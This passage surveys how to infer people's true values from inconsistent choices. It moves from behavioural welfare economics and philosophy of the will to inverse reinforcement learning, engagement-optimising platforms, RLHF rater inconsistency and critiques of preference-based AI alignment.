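Hausman replied that we can learn what Joe prefers without supposing an inner agent. He argued that if Joe is generally concerned about his health and regrets his sugar binges, then health matters more to him than sweets do. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond in *‘On the Econ within’* by adding details about Joe. He also values small pleasures and thinks a person can be too rigid. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might have regretted the fruit if he had bought it only because he couldn't afford the cake.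 If we asked him which Joe is his true self, his answer might depend on where he was at the time.

DesRoches gives a more promising reply in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*. Suppose Joe is committed to his health, meaning that he cares about it, thinks he has good reasons to, and continues to do so from one situation to the next. He plans his meals accordingly. He could drink a litre of water before lunch to dull his cravings, but he would be more comfortable simply keeping to the plan. If he takes the cake anyway, he has gone wrong by a standard he really holds. DesRoches doesn't claim that every choice falls under such a commitment. The account works well for people who have one, and repeated questions can help identify them. But a man committed to his health may still allow himself cake now and then, and if so, his commitment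 won't settle what he should have for lunch today.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purifying Joe's preferences does not require an agent inside him who reasons perfectly, which answers the charge about psychology. But there may be several ways to make his attitudes fit together, as there were for the student with the money-pump problem.

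Bernheim uses the standard formula for present bias to show how serious this difficulty is. The person from the section on self-control gives today a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 0.7. Perhaps she truly prefers $120 tomorrow to $100 today, but the pull of the present makes her take the $100. Or perhaps she truly values each day at 0.7 of the day before, so the earlier $100 is always better for her, and an irrational anxiety about the future makes her choose the $120 when both payments are a month away. Both explanations imply the same choices on every date, so an economist cannot determine from her choices whether to correct her impatience or her patience.

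People can still tidy up inconsistent answers for practical purposes. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only some inconsistent survey answers. They propose fitting a psychological model to the answers and then removing the parts that count as bias under Savage's theory. Infante and colleagues accept this as a way to make messy data usable. Similarly, an economist studying unemployment may have to assign one address to someone with two homes, without claiming to have discovered where she really lives.

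### Choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Antonio Rangel gave up the search for a hidden ranking. They propose that *x* ranks above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Let *C*(*A*, *d*) be what she picks from menu *A* in circumstances *d*, such as the time of day or the position of the cake. Then

*x* P\* *y* if *y* is not in *C*(*A*, *d*) for any *A* that contains both options and any *d*.

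The rule can apply to people whose choices run in a circle, such as Nora with her three gyms. Offered two at a time, she picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. Suppose she picks B when all three are available. She never takes A when B is available, so B ranks above A, written B P\* A. She never takes C when A is available, so A ranks above C. But she has taken each of B and C when the other was available, so the rule leaves those two unranked.

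If we know what she would pick from every menu, the ranking itself cannot be circular. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, each option would rule out another, so she could pick nothing from a menu of all three, even though she has to pick something.

The rule is also useful when irrelevant numbers affect the prices people ask. Suppose a man would listen to an unpleasant noise for 40 cents or more after hearing one number, and for 60 cents or more after hearing another. An economist can conclude that he is better off with the noise and 70 cents than with neither, and worse off with the noise and 30 cents. Between 40 and 60 cents, the rule gives no answer. If the numbers affected him less, this range would shrink, and if they had no effect, the rule would give the same results as ordinary revealed preference.

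The rule gives much less guidance when someone chooses one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. The person with the weight of 0.7 might have a choice between $100 on 30 June and a larger sum on 1 July. In May she takes any larger sum, but on 30 June she takes it only if it is more than about $143, because 0.7 × 143 is roughly 100. For any sum between $100 and $143, including the $120 in the earlier example, the rule therefore ranks neither option above the other.

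Choices made in stages can make matters worse. Suppose she spends money on the day she gets it. On Monday she can choose to receive $100 or $110 on Wednesday, but if she chooses the $110, she can swap it on Tuesday for $80 paid immediately. On Tuesday she would swap, because the $110 would then be worth only 77 to her. She foresees this on Monday, when $80 on Tuesday is worth 56 to her and $100 on Wednesday is worth 70, so she takes the $100. Because she has now chosen $100 when $110 on the same day was available, $110 on Wednesday no longer ranks above $100 on Wednesday under the rule.

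### Leaving out mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to leave out some choices for a good reason. We might drop choices made in stages because they mix conflicting points of view. If we count only decisions that she settles all at once, the $110 ranks above the $100 again. But her decisions in May and on 30 June still conflict, and both still count because each is a single decision made from one point of view.

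Bernheim is not convinced that we should side with the choice she makes in May, although the earlier evidence on self-control seemed to favour it because she makes an exception only for today. One could argue that people think more clearly about distant rewards, or that they appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Counting the days on which she holds each view does not settle the matter, since people may choose best in rare circumstances. Asking her in May which of her choices should count does not settle it either, because in May she already favours waiting. We could then ask her whether that answer should count, and so on without end.

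Bernheim thinks mistakes about facts are a better reason to leave choices out. Suppose a man chooses *x* when someone describes both options aloud, but *y* when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should go by his choice of *x*, because he didn't understand his options when he chose *y*. We can establish that without any view about which option he ought to want.

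The same reasoning helps with one of Nora's decisions. Suppose she signs a monthly contract because she expects to visit nine times a month, but buys ten-visit passes after seeing a record of her attendance. If we count both choices, the rule gives no ranking. If we leave out the contract because she misjudged how often she would go, the pass ranks above it. But when she chooses the sofa over the gym on a wet Tuesday, she knows what both offer, so we have no such reason to leave out that choice.

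In a 2004 paper on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that drugs disrupt a brain system that uses cues to predict rewards. On their account, an addict who sees a needle or a familiar street corner chooses based on a false forecast, so his choices away from such cues are better evidence of what he values. Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking could support a similar conclusion. But if the cue makes the addict want the drug without changing what he expects from it, he has made no mistake about the facts, and excluding his choice requires some further argument.

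Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives the objections to an inner rational agent. That seems right for the basic rule, which works even if nobody has a hidden ranking. Excluding mistaken choices brings back part of the problem, because somebody has to decide which choices are mistaken. Counting only false beliefs about the options as mistakes keeps that problem small but leaves many conflicts unresolved. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim writes that he no longer fully agrees with all his earlier positions.

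### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden thinks economists should stop trying to work out which choices are right. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden, 2005), he imagines going into a shop on a hot day to buy a newspaper and passing a cabinet of cold, sweet drinks. He is torn, because he is thirsty but usually dislikes sweet drinks. He buys one, but wouldn't have if the cans had been on a lower shelf. His preference for the drink is unstable, and he may even know that, but he still values being able to act on it.

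Sugden proposes judging an economy by the opportunities it gives people. In the simplest case, a person has more opportunity if she can do everything she could do before and something more. This does not assume that her preferences are consistent. He reports that when people face the same choice twice within a few minutes, they choose differently about a quarter of the time. Someone who does so can still value having both options throughout. She also does not need a reason for wanting what she chooses. Sugden thinks his critics confuse a preference, which may be fleeting, with the considered judgement that it is good to be free to act on one's preferences.

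Commitment is an obvious difficulty for a standard based on opportunity, because the Filipino savers who locked their accounts gave up an opportunity and gained only the restriction. Sugden allows that a person can value freedom of choice in general and still welcome particular limits on it. A locked account could also be described as an extra opportunity, since nobody had to open one. But once the account is open, a saver who wants her money back disagrees with her earlier self about which opportunity matters. Opportunity alone can't settle that disagreement, or rank a town with only a gym against a town with only a swimming pool.

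*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) argues that Sugden's alternative has limitations too, and Sugden (2023) acknowledges in a lecture that few people have adopted it. For anyone who wants to know what Nora values, the main limitation is that Sugden deliberately leaves the question to her. A town council can follow his approach by building both a gym and a pool, but the approach doesn't help a friend who has to choose a birthday present for her.

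### What makes a value one's own

Philosophers begin with someone whose behaviour plainly doesn't express his values, and ask what makes those values his. In the standard case, from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), an addict craves a drug but also wants to stay off it. He hates his addiction and wants the second desire to be the one he acts on, but he always acts on the craving.

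Frankfurt calls a desire about one's own desires a higher-order desire. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, so when he takes the drug, he is moved by a force he does not accept as his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, who is glad to have the craving, and with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires wins. All three might buy the same amount of the drug at every price, so an economist who saw only their purchases could not distinguish them.

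Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a higher-order desire is still a desire. It gives the addict one more thing that he wants, and it is unclear why it should settle the conflict. He might wish to be rid of the craving only because his father taught him to be ashamed of it, and he might wish to be rid of the shame too. Frankfurt replied that a person can stop this regress by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. He later required only that the person be satisfied with where he stands, with no wish to change it. This condition works for an addict who is steadily unwilling, but it yields two answers for one who is satisfied with abstaining at breakfast and with using at midnight.

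Watson looks instead to what the addict judges worth doing. A man who loses badly at squash may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket without seeing anything good about doing so. Similarly, the unwilling addict wants the drug but judges that, all things considered, he should leave it alone. On this view, his values are the considerations behind that judgement. They have authority because he regards them as reasons, and he need not regard his desires that way. This account is the closest of the three to the meaning of "value" used so far.

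The view that a person's values are what he judges best has two weaknesses. First, craving can change a person's judgement as well as make him act against it, so an addict may sincerely conclude that one last dose is best and think otherwise an hour later. Second, people do not always care most about what they judge best. Watson himself conceded in 1987 that someone can wholeheartedly do something he does not think best, because it is fun or he loves it. The experiments on choice blindness also suggest that an addict's account of his values needs some support from what he does.

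Donald Davidson, writing mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, asked how we can know what anyone believes or wants. What a person does depends on both, as with Sam and the wasabi. Davidson answered that we have to assume the person is mostly coherent and mostly right about obvious things. If we found no coherence in what someone did, we would have no grounds for attributing beliefs or desires to him.

On this view, we find out what the addict values by looking for the interpretation that makes the best sense of his life as a whole, not by finding a special kind of desire or judgement in him. He flushes his supply down the toilet, gives his wages to his sister and rings the clinic, and then he buys more. All of this makes sense if he values sobriety and is overcome by craving, whereas valuing the drug would explain only the purchase. Davidson thought that someone can act against his own best judgement,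 but that explaining this may mean treating his mind as having partly separate parts, each of them fairly coherent.

Davidson's argument limits how incoherent people can turn out to be, but it is not enough to support purification, which needs much more than general coherence. We can make good sense of Joe without supposing that he has a settled view of cake and fruit. The argument also creates a problem for anyone looking for evidence of unity. If we have to assume that a person is largely coherent before we can interpret him, we can't then present his general coherence as a discovery, and can only discover where it breaks down.

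All three philosophers would say that the steadily unwilling addict values sobriety. So would Bernheim and Rangel, if they are right to leave out choices made near cues. They agree because this addict has everything they look for: a desire to be free of the craving, a firm judgement against the drug, and many attempts to stop. It is harder to say what someone values if they want to quit every morning and dismiss the idea every night.

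### Observers and the "true self"

When people interpret someone like that, they may choose the side they agree with. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied this in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). They described people who had changed and asked participants whether each change had brought out the person's true self. Participants said so more often when the change was morally good, such as a neglectful father becoming a caring one, than when it was bad. When a change was one that liberals and conservatives disagree about, each group tended to see the true self in the behaviour it approved of.

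In the last of their three studies, the person described had conflicting beliefs and feelings. In one version, a man called Mark believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. In another, he believes it is perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Participants' own values influenced whether they located his true self in his belief or his feeling. They did not consistently side with his belief, as they should have if they thought the true self consists of considered beliefs, which Watson's theory might suggest, or with his feelings, as they should have if they thought it consists of feelings.

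These studies examine how observers talk about the true self, so they don't show that nobody has one, but they are a good reason to distrust observers who claim to recognize it. A health official is likely to think that Joe in front of the mirror is the real Joe, while a pastry chef may disagree. One safeguard is to reverse the example. Suppose Joe is an anxious dieter who plans every morning to skip lunch, eats it anyway and regrets it in front of the mirror. An official who would go by his regret about cake but not his regret about lunch is relying on a view about what is good for Joe, which may well be correct but did not come from Joe's choices.

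### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued since the 1990s that even someone with no cravings, no false beliefs and no conflict between her morning and evening preferences may lack a complete ranking of her options. Suppose Nora could become a lawyer or a philosopher. She knows both careers well, has thought about them for a year, and judges neither to be better than the other. An economist would normally conclude that she is indifferent. But if she ranks the two careers equally, a small improvement to the legal career, such as an extra $500 a year, should make it better than philosophy in her judgement. Yet she may still judge neither career to be better.

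Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz held instead that some options can't be compared at all. John Broome thinks it can be vague which of two options is better, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Or perhaps one career is better for Nora, and she doesn't know which. Her choices alone would not show which explanation is right, or even rule out indifference combined with noise, since $500 will seldom sway someone whose answers vary a great deal from day to day. Some of the people who wavered between closely matched kidney patients may have been indifferent, and others may have faced a hard choice.

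If Chang is right, stable values can produce inconsistent choices. Call the legal career L, the same career with $500 more L+, and philosophy P. Nora always takes L+ over L. Since neither L nor L+ is better or worse than P, she may reasonably choose P over L+ on one occasion and L over P on another. These three choices form a cycle, though she has not changed her mind or made a mistake. She could lose $500 by swapping L+ for P and then P for L. She can avoid this without ranking the two careers if she remembers what she has given up and refuses the second swap.

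Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks L+ above L and leaves philosophy unranked against both, which matches what Nora thinks. But the rule would also leave a pair unranked if she had merely given in to temptation on one of the occasions, so a missing ranking doesn't show which kind of conflict she has.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang suggests that when a person's reasons don't settle a choice, she can commit herself to one option and thereby give herself a new reason to prefer it. Suppose Nora commits herself to philosophy over law. Ten years later she turns down a well-paid job at a law firm without hesitation, and her choices since the decision fit a single ranking. An economist looking at these choices would infer that she had valued philosophy more all along. If she had committed herself to law instead, he would have been just as confident that she had always preferred law.

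## Algorithms that learn values from human behaviour

An economist who misreads Nora's decision to study philosophy only ends up with a false belief about her, but an engineer who makes the same mistake may build a system that acts on it by choosing what she watches or spending her money.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores every action in every situation. The software then learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from a person's policy to a reward function that would explain it. Software that has inferred that a commuter wants to arrive by nine can find another route when her usual road is closed, whereas software that only copies her usual drive can't.

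The earliest algorithms looked for a reward function under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives. Since people make mistakes, most later ones use a noisy-choice rule, under which a person usually picks the better option and seldom picks a much worse one. If *U* is the utility of an option to her, the chance that she picks A over B is

*P*(A) = e^(*bU*(A)) / (e^(*bU*(A)) + e^(*bU*(B))).

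The number *b* measures how reliably she chooses. At *b* = 0 she chooses at random, and when *b* is large she almost always picks the better option. Boerstler and colleagues used the same rule to estimate how much weight people gave to each detail about a kidney patient.

Suppose Nora picks A over B 75 percent of the time, so the odds are three to one. Dividing *P*(A) by *P*(B) and taking logarithms gives

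*b*[*U*(A) − *U*(B)] = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

If we set *b* to 1, A is worth about 1.1 more to her than B. This gap is measured relative to how unreliable her choices are, so with *b* = 2, a gap of 0.55 would produce the same choices.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on this rule too. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements of its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers receive a high predicted reward. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and Lambert thinks it mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to specify. He also warns that the predicted reward is at best a stand-in for what the engineers want.

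In RLHF, a 75 percent preference for answer A usually means that three in four raters preferred A, because a rater rarely sees the same pair of answers twice. A single reward model then treats disagreement between raters as if it were noise in one person's choices.

### What 75 percent can mean

Even when all the choices are Nora's, the gap of 1.1 assumes that she has one set of values. She might instead have one outlook that always favours A and governs three-quarters of her choices, and another that always favours B and governs the rest. Or two outlooks might each govern half her choices, one always favouring A and the other indifferent, and she would still choose A three-quarters of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). A system that acts for her should always give her A if she has one ranking, but if she has two opposed outlooks, always giving her A goes against one of them every time.

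A third option can help to separate these cases. Suppose she also picks B over C 75 percent of the time.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking with the noisy-choice rule | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Two opposite rankings, one governing three-quarters of choices | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| One ranking, and a slip a quarter of the time whatever the stakes | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Under the noisy-choice rule, the two gaps add up to 2.2, which implies that she picks A over C about 90 percent of the time. If she does so only 75 percent of the time, the rule doesn't describe her choices. But her choices still don't show whether she has two outlooks, or has one and sometimes makes careless mistakes. To find out, we would need to know when she made each choice, or have independent evidence about her mistakes.

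### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her actual policy is *p*(*R*). To recover *R*, the learner needs to know something about *p*.

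They assume that the learner already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help. Even then, very different explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

| What Nora values | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Health more than rest | She gives too much weight to whatever is immediate |
| Exactly what she does | She always takes the action with the highest reward |
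| The opposite of what she does | She always takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Nothing | She behaves the same way whatever the rewards |

Any reward function fits Nora's behaviour, because some planner can turn it into the policy she follows. Bernheim's two explanations of the choice between $100 and $120 were a small example of the same problem.

A system that acts for Nora can't eliminate the risk of a large loss by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. A policy's loss is the gap between its score and the best possible score under the same reward function. Suppose the largest loss that any policy could cause under any reward function is 10 points, and that policy X causes it under the reward function *R*. Under *R*, the system's own policy either falls at least 5 points short of the best or scores at least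 5 points more than X. In the second case, if the sign of every reward is reversed, the system's policy scores at least 5 points less than X, so its loss is again at least 5 points. Since both reward functions fit Nora's behaviour, the system can't rule out a loss of half the maximum, whichever policy it chooses.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Nora's behaviour has 1,000 bits. The explanation that she values exactly what she does needs perhaps 10 more bits to turn a list of her actions into a reward function. No rival can be much shorter than 1,000 bits, since it also has to reproduce her behaviour. But a sensible explanation also has to specify the size of each of her biases, such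 as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. If that brings it to 1,200 bits, a learner that prefers short programs will reject it.

That empty explanations are short is nearly proven, apart from some dependence on the programming language. That sensible ones are longer is only a conjecture, and the evidence offered for it is that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them. The conjecture may be wrong, because the shortest way to reproduce everything Nora would do may be to describe her real aims and how she really pursues them. The empty explanations would then have to contain that description too, plus a few bits to disguise it.

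Even so, the sensible explanation would have only a small advantage. We can reverse the sign of her rewards and have the planner reverse it back, so that she hates health but pursues the opposite of what she wants. If this takes 5 extra bits, and each bit halves an explanation's probability, the sensible version is only 32 times as likely. A change of programming language could eliminate that advantage, so a designer can't rely on simplicity to pick out the sensible explanation.

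Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no observation of behaviour can supply them. People must already share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

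### Adding assumptions about error

The noisy-choice rule is such an assumption, and it works badly when errors are systematic. Suppose an evening on the sofa is worth 8 to Nora, all of it immediate, while the benefits of the gym all come later. If she picks the sofa 75 percent of the time, the rule implies that the gym counts for about 6.9 when she chooses, 1.1 less than the sofa. An algorithm that assumes no present bias will treat 6.9 as the gym's full worth to her. If present bias lowered that figure, the estimate is too low, and another year of observations would only make the algorithm more confident in it.

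Owain Evans and colleagues have built models that estimate preferences together with biases such as present bias. If the algorithm assumes that Nora counts later benefits at 0.7 of their value, the gym is worth 6.9/0.7, or about 9.9, which is more than the sofa. But if it assumes 0.9, the gym is worth only about 7.7, which is again less than the sofa. The experiments on self-control produced estimates that would support either answer.

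In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) propose learning the right figure from tasks in which we already know what someone is trying to achieve. For example, if Nora is playing a game for points, her departures from the best strategy show how she plans. The algorithm can then use this to interpret her behaviour where her aims are unknown.

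This answers the impossibility result because it adds information that her behaviour alone could not provide. But it assumes that people plan in much the same way in both settings. The evidence casts doubt on this, since both consistency and present bias seemed to depend on the setting. If the algorithm estimated a bias from a points game, that estimate might be too high or too low for the gym.

A person's bias can help an algorithm infer her values if the algorithm models the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole who could go for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her move doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk, and her direction reveals which reward she values more. But an observer who didn't know she was over-optimistic might conclude that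 she doesn't mind falling into the hole.

Some wrong assumptions do less damage. If an algorithm sets *b* to 2 when its true value is 1, it underestimates the gap between A and B by half but still ranks them correctly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) establishes, for each of the standard models of behaviour, how many reward functions remain possible and exactly how far a person can depart from the model before it leads to false conclusions about her rewards. Designers can use such results to find out which assumptions matter, but they still need evidence for those assumptions from elsewhere.

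### Platforms and their users

Online platforms learn from far more choices than any experiment does, and much of what they record is engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan ask what a well-meaning platform could learn from engagement alone. They model a user with two systems. System 2 is forward-looking and determines whether she uses the platform. Once she is there, an impulsive system 1 can keep her watching, whether or not this is worthwhile by system 2's standards.

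In a simplified version, suppose Nora opens a video app for something worth 10 to her, and each clip she watches takes up time worth 1. After each clip, system 1's urge to continue ends with probability *α*, so an average session lasts 1/*α* clips. At *α* = 0.2, she watches five clips and gains 5. If the platform finds more tempting clips and *α* falls to 0.125, she watches eight and gains only 2. Engagement has risen by 60 percent, and the platform may conclude that she likes the change. If *α* falls below 0.1, an average session leaves her worse off, and she deletes the app.

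Kleinberg and colleagues find this pattern in their full model, where engagement can climb steadily until users suddenly quit. Other changes, such as more useful clips, can raise both engagement and welfare. Viewing time alone therefore doesn't show whether an app has become better or harder to put down. The model assumes only that people start watching for one reason and continue for another. It doesn't require the brain to contain two systems, an idea that the experiments on fast and slow judgement left in doubt.

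In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's engagement-based algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted. About 800 users judged posts the algorithm had chosen for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it had picked. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but may also have favoured people's own political side. Stated preferences are therefore a useful but not neutral check on engagement. People may also say they want calm and balanced news because they would like to be the kind of reader who does.

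Users could also try to train the algorithm themselves by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025) calculates what this would take in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. As before, system 2 decides whether to start an item and system 1 decides how long to continue. The algorithm recommends whatever it expects to produce the most engagement, and infers the kind of user from each response.

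Suppose Nora watches a tempting clip for ten minutes on average once she opens it, and a useful one for five. If she opens every useful clip she sees, showing her useful clips produces more engagement only when she opens fewer than half of the tempting ones. Even then, if most users really do prefer the tempting clips, the algorithm will show her those until her behaviour distinguishes her from the majority.

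Refusing a tempting clip means giving up something she values. Suppose a tempting clip is worth 8 and a useful one 10, and she gives each recommendation a fraction *γ* of the weight of the one before. If she always accepts the tempting clips, she gets a total of 8/(1 − *γ*). If she refuses the first and the algorithm then switches to useful ones, she gets nothing at first and 10*γ*/(1 − *γ*) afterwards. Refusing is better only if *γ* is above 0.8 or, in Shirali's terms, if her horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), is longer than five recommendations. If the tempting clip were worth 9.5, her horizon would have to be longer than twenty. A user whose horizon is too short keeps accepting the tempting clips, and the algorithm classifies her as someone who prefers them.

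A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. Suppose that effort lowers Nora's payoff by 1. She can press the button and still watch almost half of the tempting clips she sees, so she gets about 4 − 1 = 3 from the first recommendation instead of nothing. The horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5.

Shirali makes the generous assumptions that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each kind of user behaves. The solution also requires the most planning from the people least able to plan, since someone who scrolls because she can't resist an immediate reward is unlikely to think twenty recommendations ahead. Shirali also stipulates that system 2 is right about what is good for her. Shirali allows that the same person may want calm music while she works and a favourite singer when she relaxes,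 so the algorithm may have to learn her aims again in each session.

### Do raters' answers contain preferences?

Raters in RLHF are asked for a considered opinion, unlike people scrolling on impulse, but they may not have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. But they point out that the same figure can also come from someone who has no view, or who is responding to the wording or order of the answers.

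They looked at two datasets in which people rated material on scales of up to 100 points. In PRISM, people rated the replies of language models. One rater saw the message "Hello" and the same friendly reply on three occasions and gave the reply 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

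The frequency of such cases depends heavily on what we compare. In PRISM, the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, and in 55 percent of a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. The wider pool probably includes different replies to the same prompt, which a careful rater ought to score differently, so the lower figure is the better guide. In PluriHarms, 17 percent of the ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points, but this comes from only three pairs of requests, which a single researcher judged equivalent.

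Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. This is their most striking result, and it depends on what "inconsistent" means. They did not ask anyone the same question twice. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

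inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of her ratings.

A ratio near 1 means her ratings within a theme are as scattered as her ratings in general. But some requests within a theme can be much more harmful than others. Suppose Ann gives 90 to each of five privacy requests, while Ben gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because he thinks some are trivial and others dangerous. Ann's ratio is 0. Ben's variance is 800, and if random sets of his ratings have an average variance of 1,000, his ratio is 0.8. He counts as much less consistent than Ann, though he might give the same ratings next week.

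The measure may also partly explain why raters with low ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than raters with high ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from this difference that inconsistency tends towards leniency. But a rater who makes exceptions within a theme will have a higher ratio and a lower average harm rating than one who condemns everything in it. Comparing raters with their own general variability corrects for some of this, but not for differences in how finely they distinguish between requests on one theme.

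Removing the inconsistent raters meant dropping the half whose inconsistency was above the median. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, verdicts changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms is usually described as having 150 requests, so 17 would be about 11 percent. The published 18.6 percent is close to the two numbers combined (28 out of 150), so it may count changes from both halves. A fairer benchmark would be how many verdicts change after dropping half the raters at random, since that alone can change close votes.

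The result shows that the choice of raters matters, but it is weak evidence that the excluded raters had no real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models. They suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items in a later session, which would be a direct and cheap test. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, a 5 percent repeat would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

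They also point out that repeating the ratings has a limit. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can give the same ratings every time even though they are answering different questions.

### Choices or instructions?

If ratings are unreliable, people could tell an AI system what they want in their own words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared this approach with learning from people's choices. They analysed data from 267 American adults, who each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing. They then chose from 13 new but similar pairs. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices from their earlier ones, and another predicted them from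 their written instructions.

The copy given past choices was right 74 percent of the time and the copy given instructions 71 percent, a difference of about 0.4 of a choice over 13 lotteries. Still, just two past choices were enough to match a person's instructions. People seem to have had trouble finding the right words. Language itself was probably adequate, since instructions that an AI model wrote in the participants' place did about as well as the choice data.

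Results varied widely between participants. Past choices were the better guide for about half of them, instructions were better for a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. When participants had to choose which agent would act for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

This result is useful to a designer who wants to predict what people will choose. It is less useful for learning what they value, because Ellis and Huang used people's later choices as the correct answers. If someone makes the same mistake in both sets of lotteries, this scoring rewards an agent that copies the mistake and penalises one that follows her instruction to avoid it. The advantage of choices was largest among people who often broke the rules of expected utility. Some of them may have written down a rule and then failed to follow it, like Nielsen and Rehbeck's students. To find out, the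 researchers would have to show people where the two agents disagreed and ask which one they would want to act for them.

Both sets of choices also came from one sitting of about half an hour and one kind of question, so they may reveal little about how someone would like an agent to invest her pension.

### Aiming at something other than preference

Suppose an AI assistant manages Nora's subscriptions, and her gym contract is about to renew. She has not gone for two months, but this morning she told the assistant that she intends to start again. An algorithm that infers her values from her visits would cancel the contract, and one that infers them from her past renewals would renew it.

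Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that alignment should start from explicit principles rather than observed behaviour, because people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. They add that many errors in behavioural data don't shrink as the data grow. For example, if a platform's data come only from users who bother to respond, a million more such responses will not correct the bias. Some current training methods already rely partly on principles, for instance by giving a model a written list of rules.

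Nielsen and Rehbeck's students fit that description, though Herweg and colleagues found that many people break such rules on purpose. The deeper difficulty is that rules of rationality concern only the form of a person's preferences. They forbid Nora's assistant from preferring renewing to pausing, pausing to cancelling, and cancelling to renewing, but they don't settle which of the three is best for her. Principles with more content, such as "protect the user's health", would settle more, but somebody has to choose them, and Nora may not agree with the choice.

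In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should be aligned with norms suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A pharmacist, for example, fills prescriptions, warns about side effects and refuses some requests. Customers can rely on her without her knowing their deepest values or trying to work out and maximize their utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject what they call the "preferentist" approach, which Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, summarize as three assumptions: preferences represent human values adequately, rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and aligning AI with data about preferences is a sound way to make it safe.

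Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most never define values and use preferences instead. This suggests that this criticism describes a real practice. However, they drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, most of which are about training on human feedback, so preferences were bound to feature heavily.

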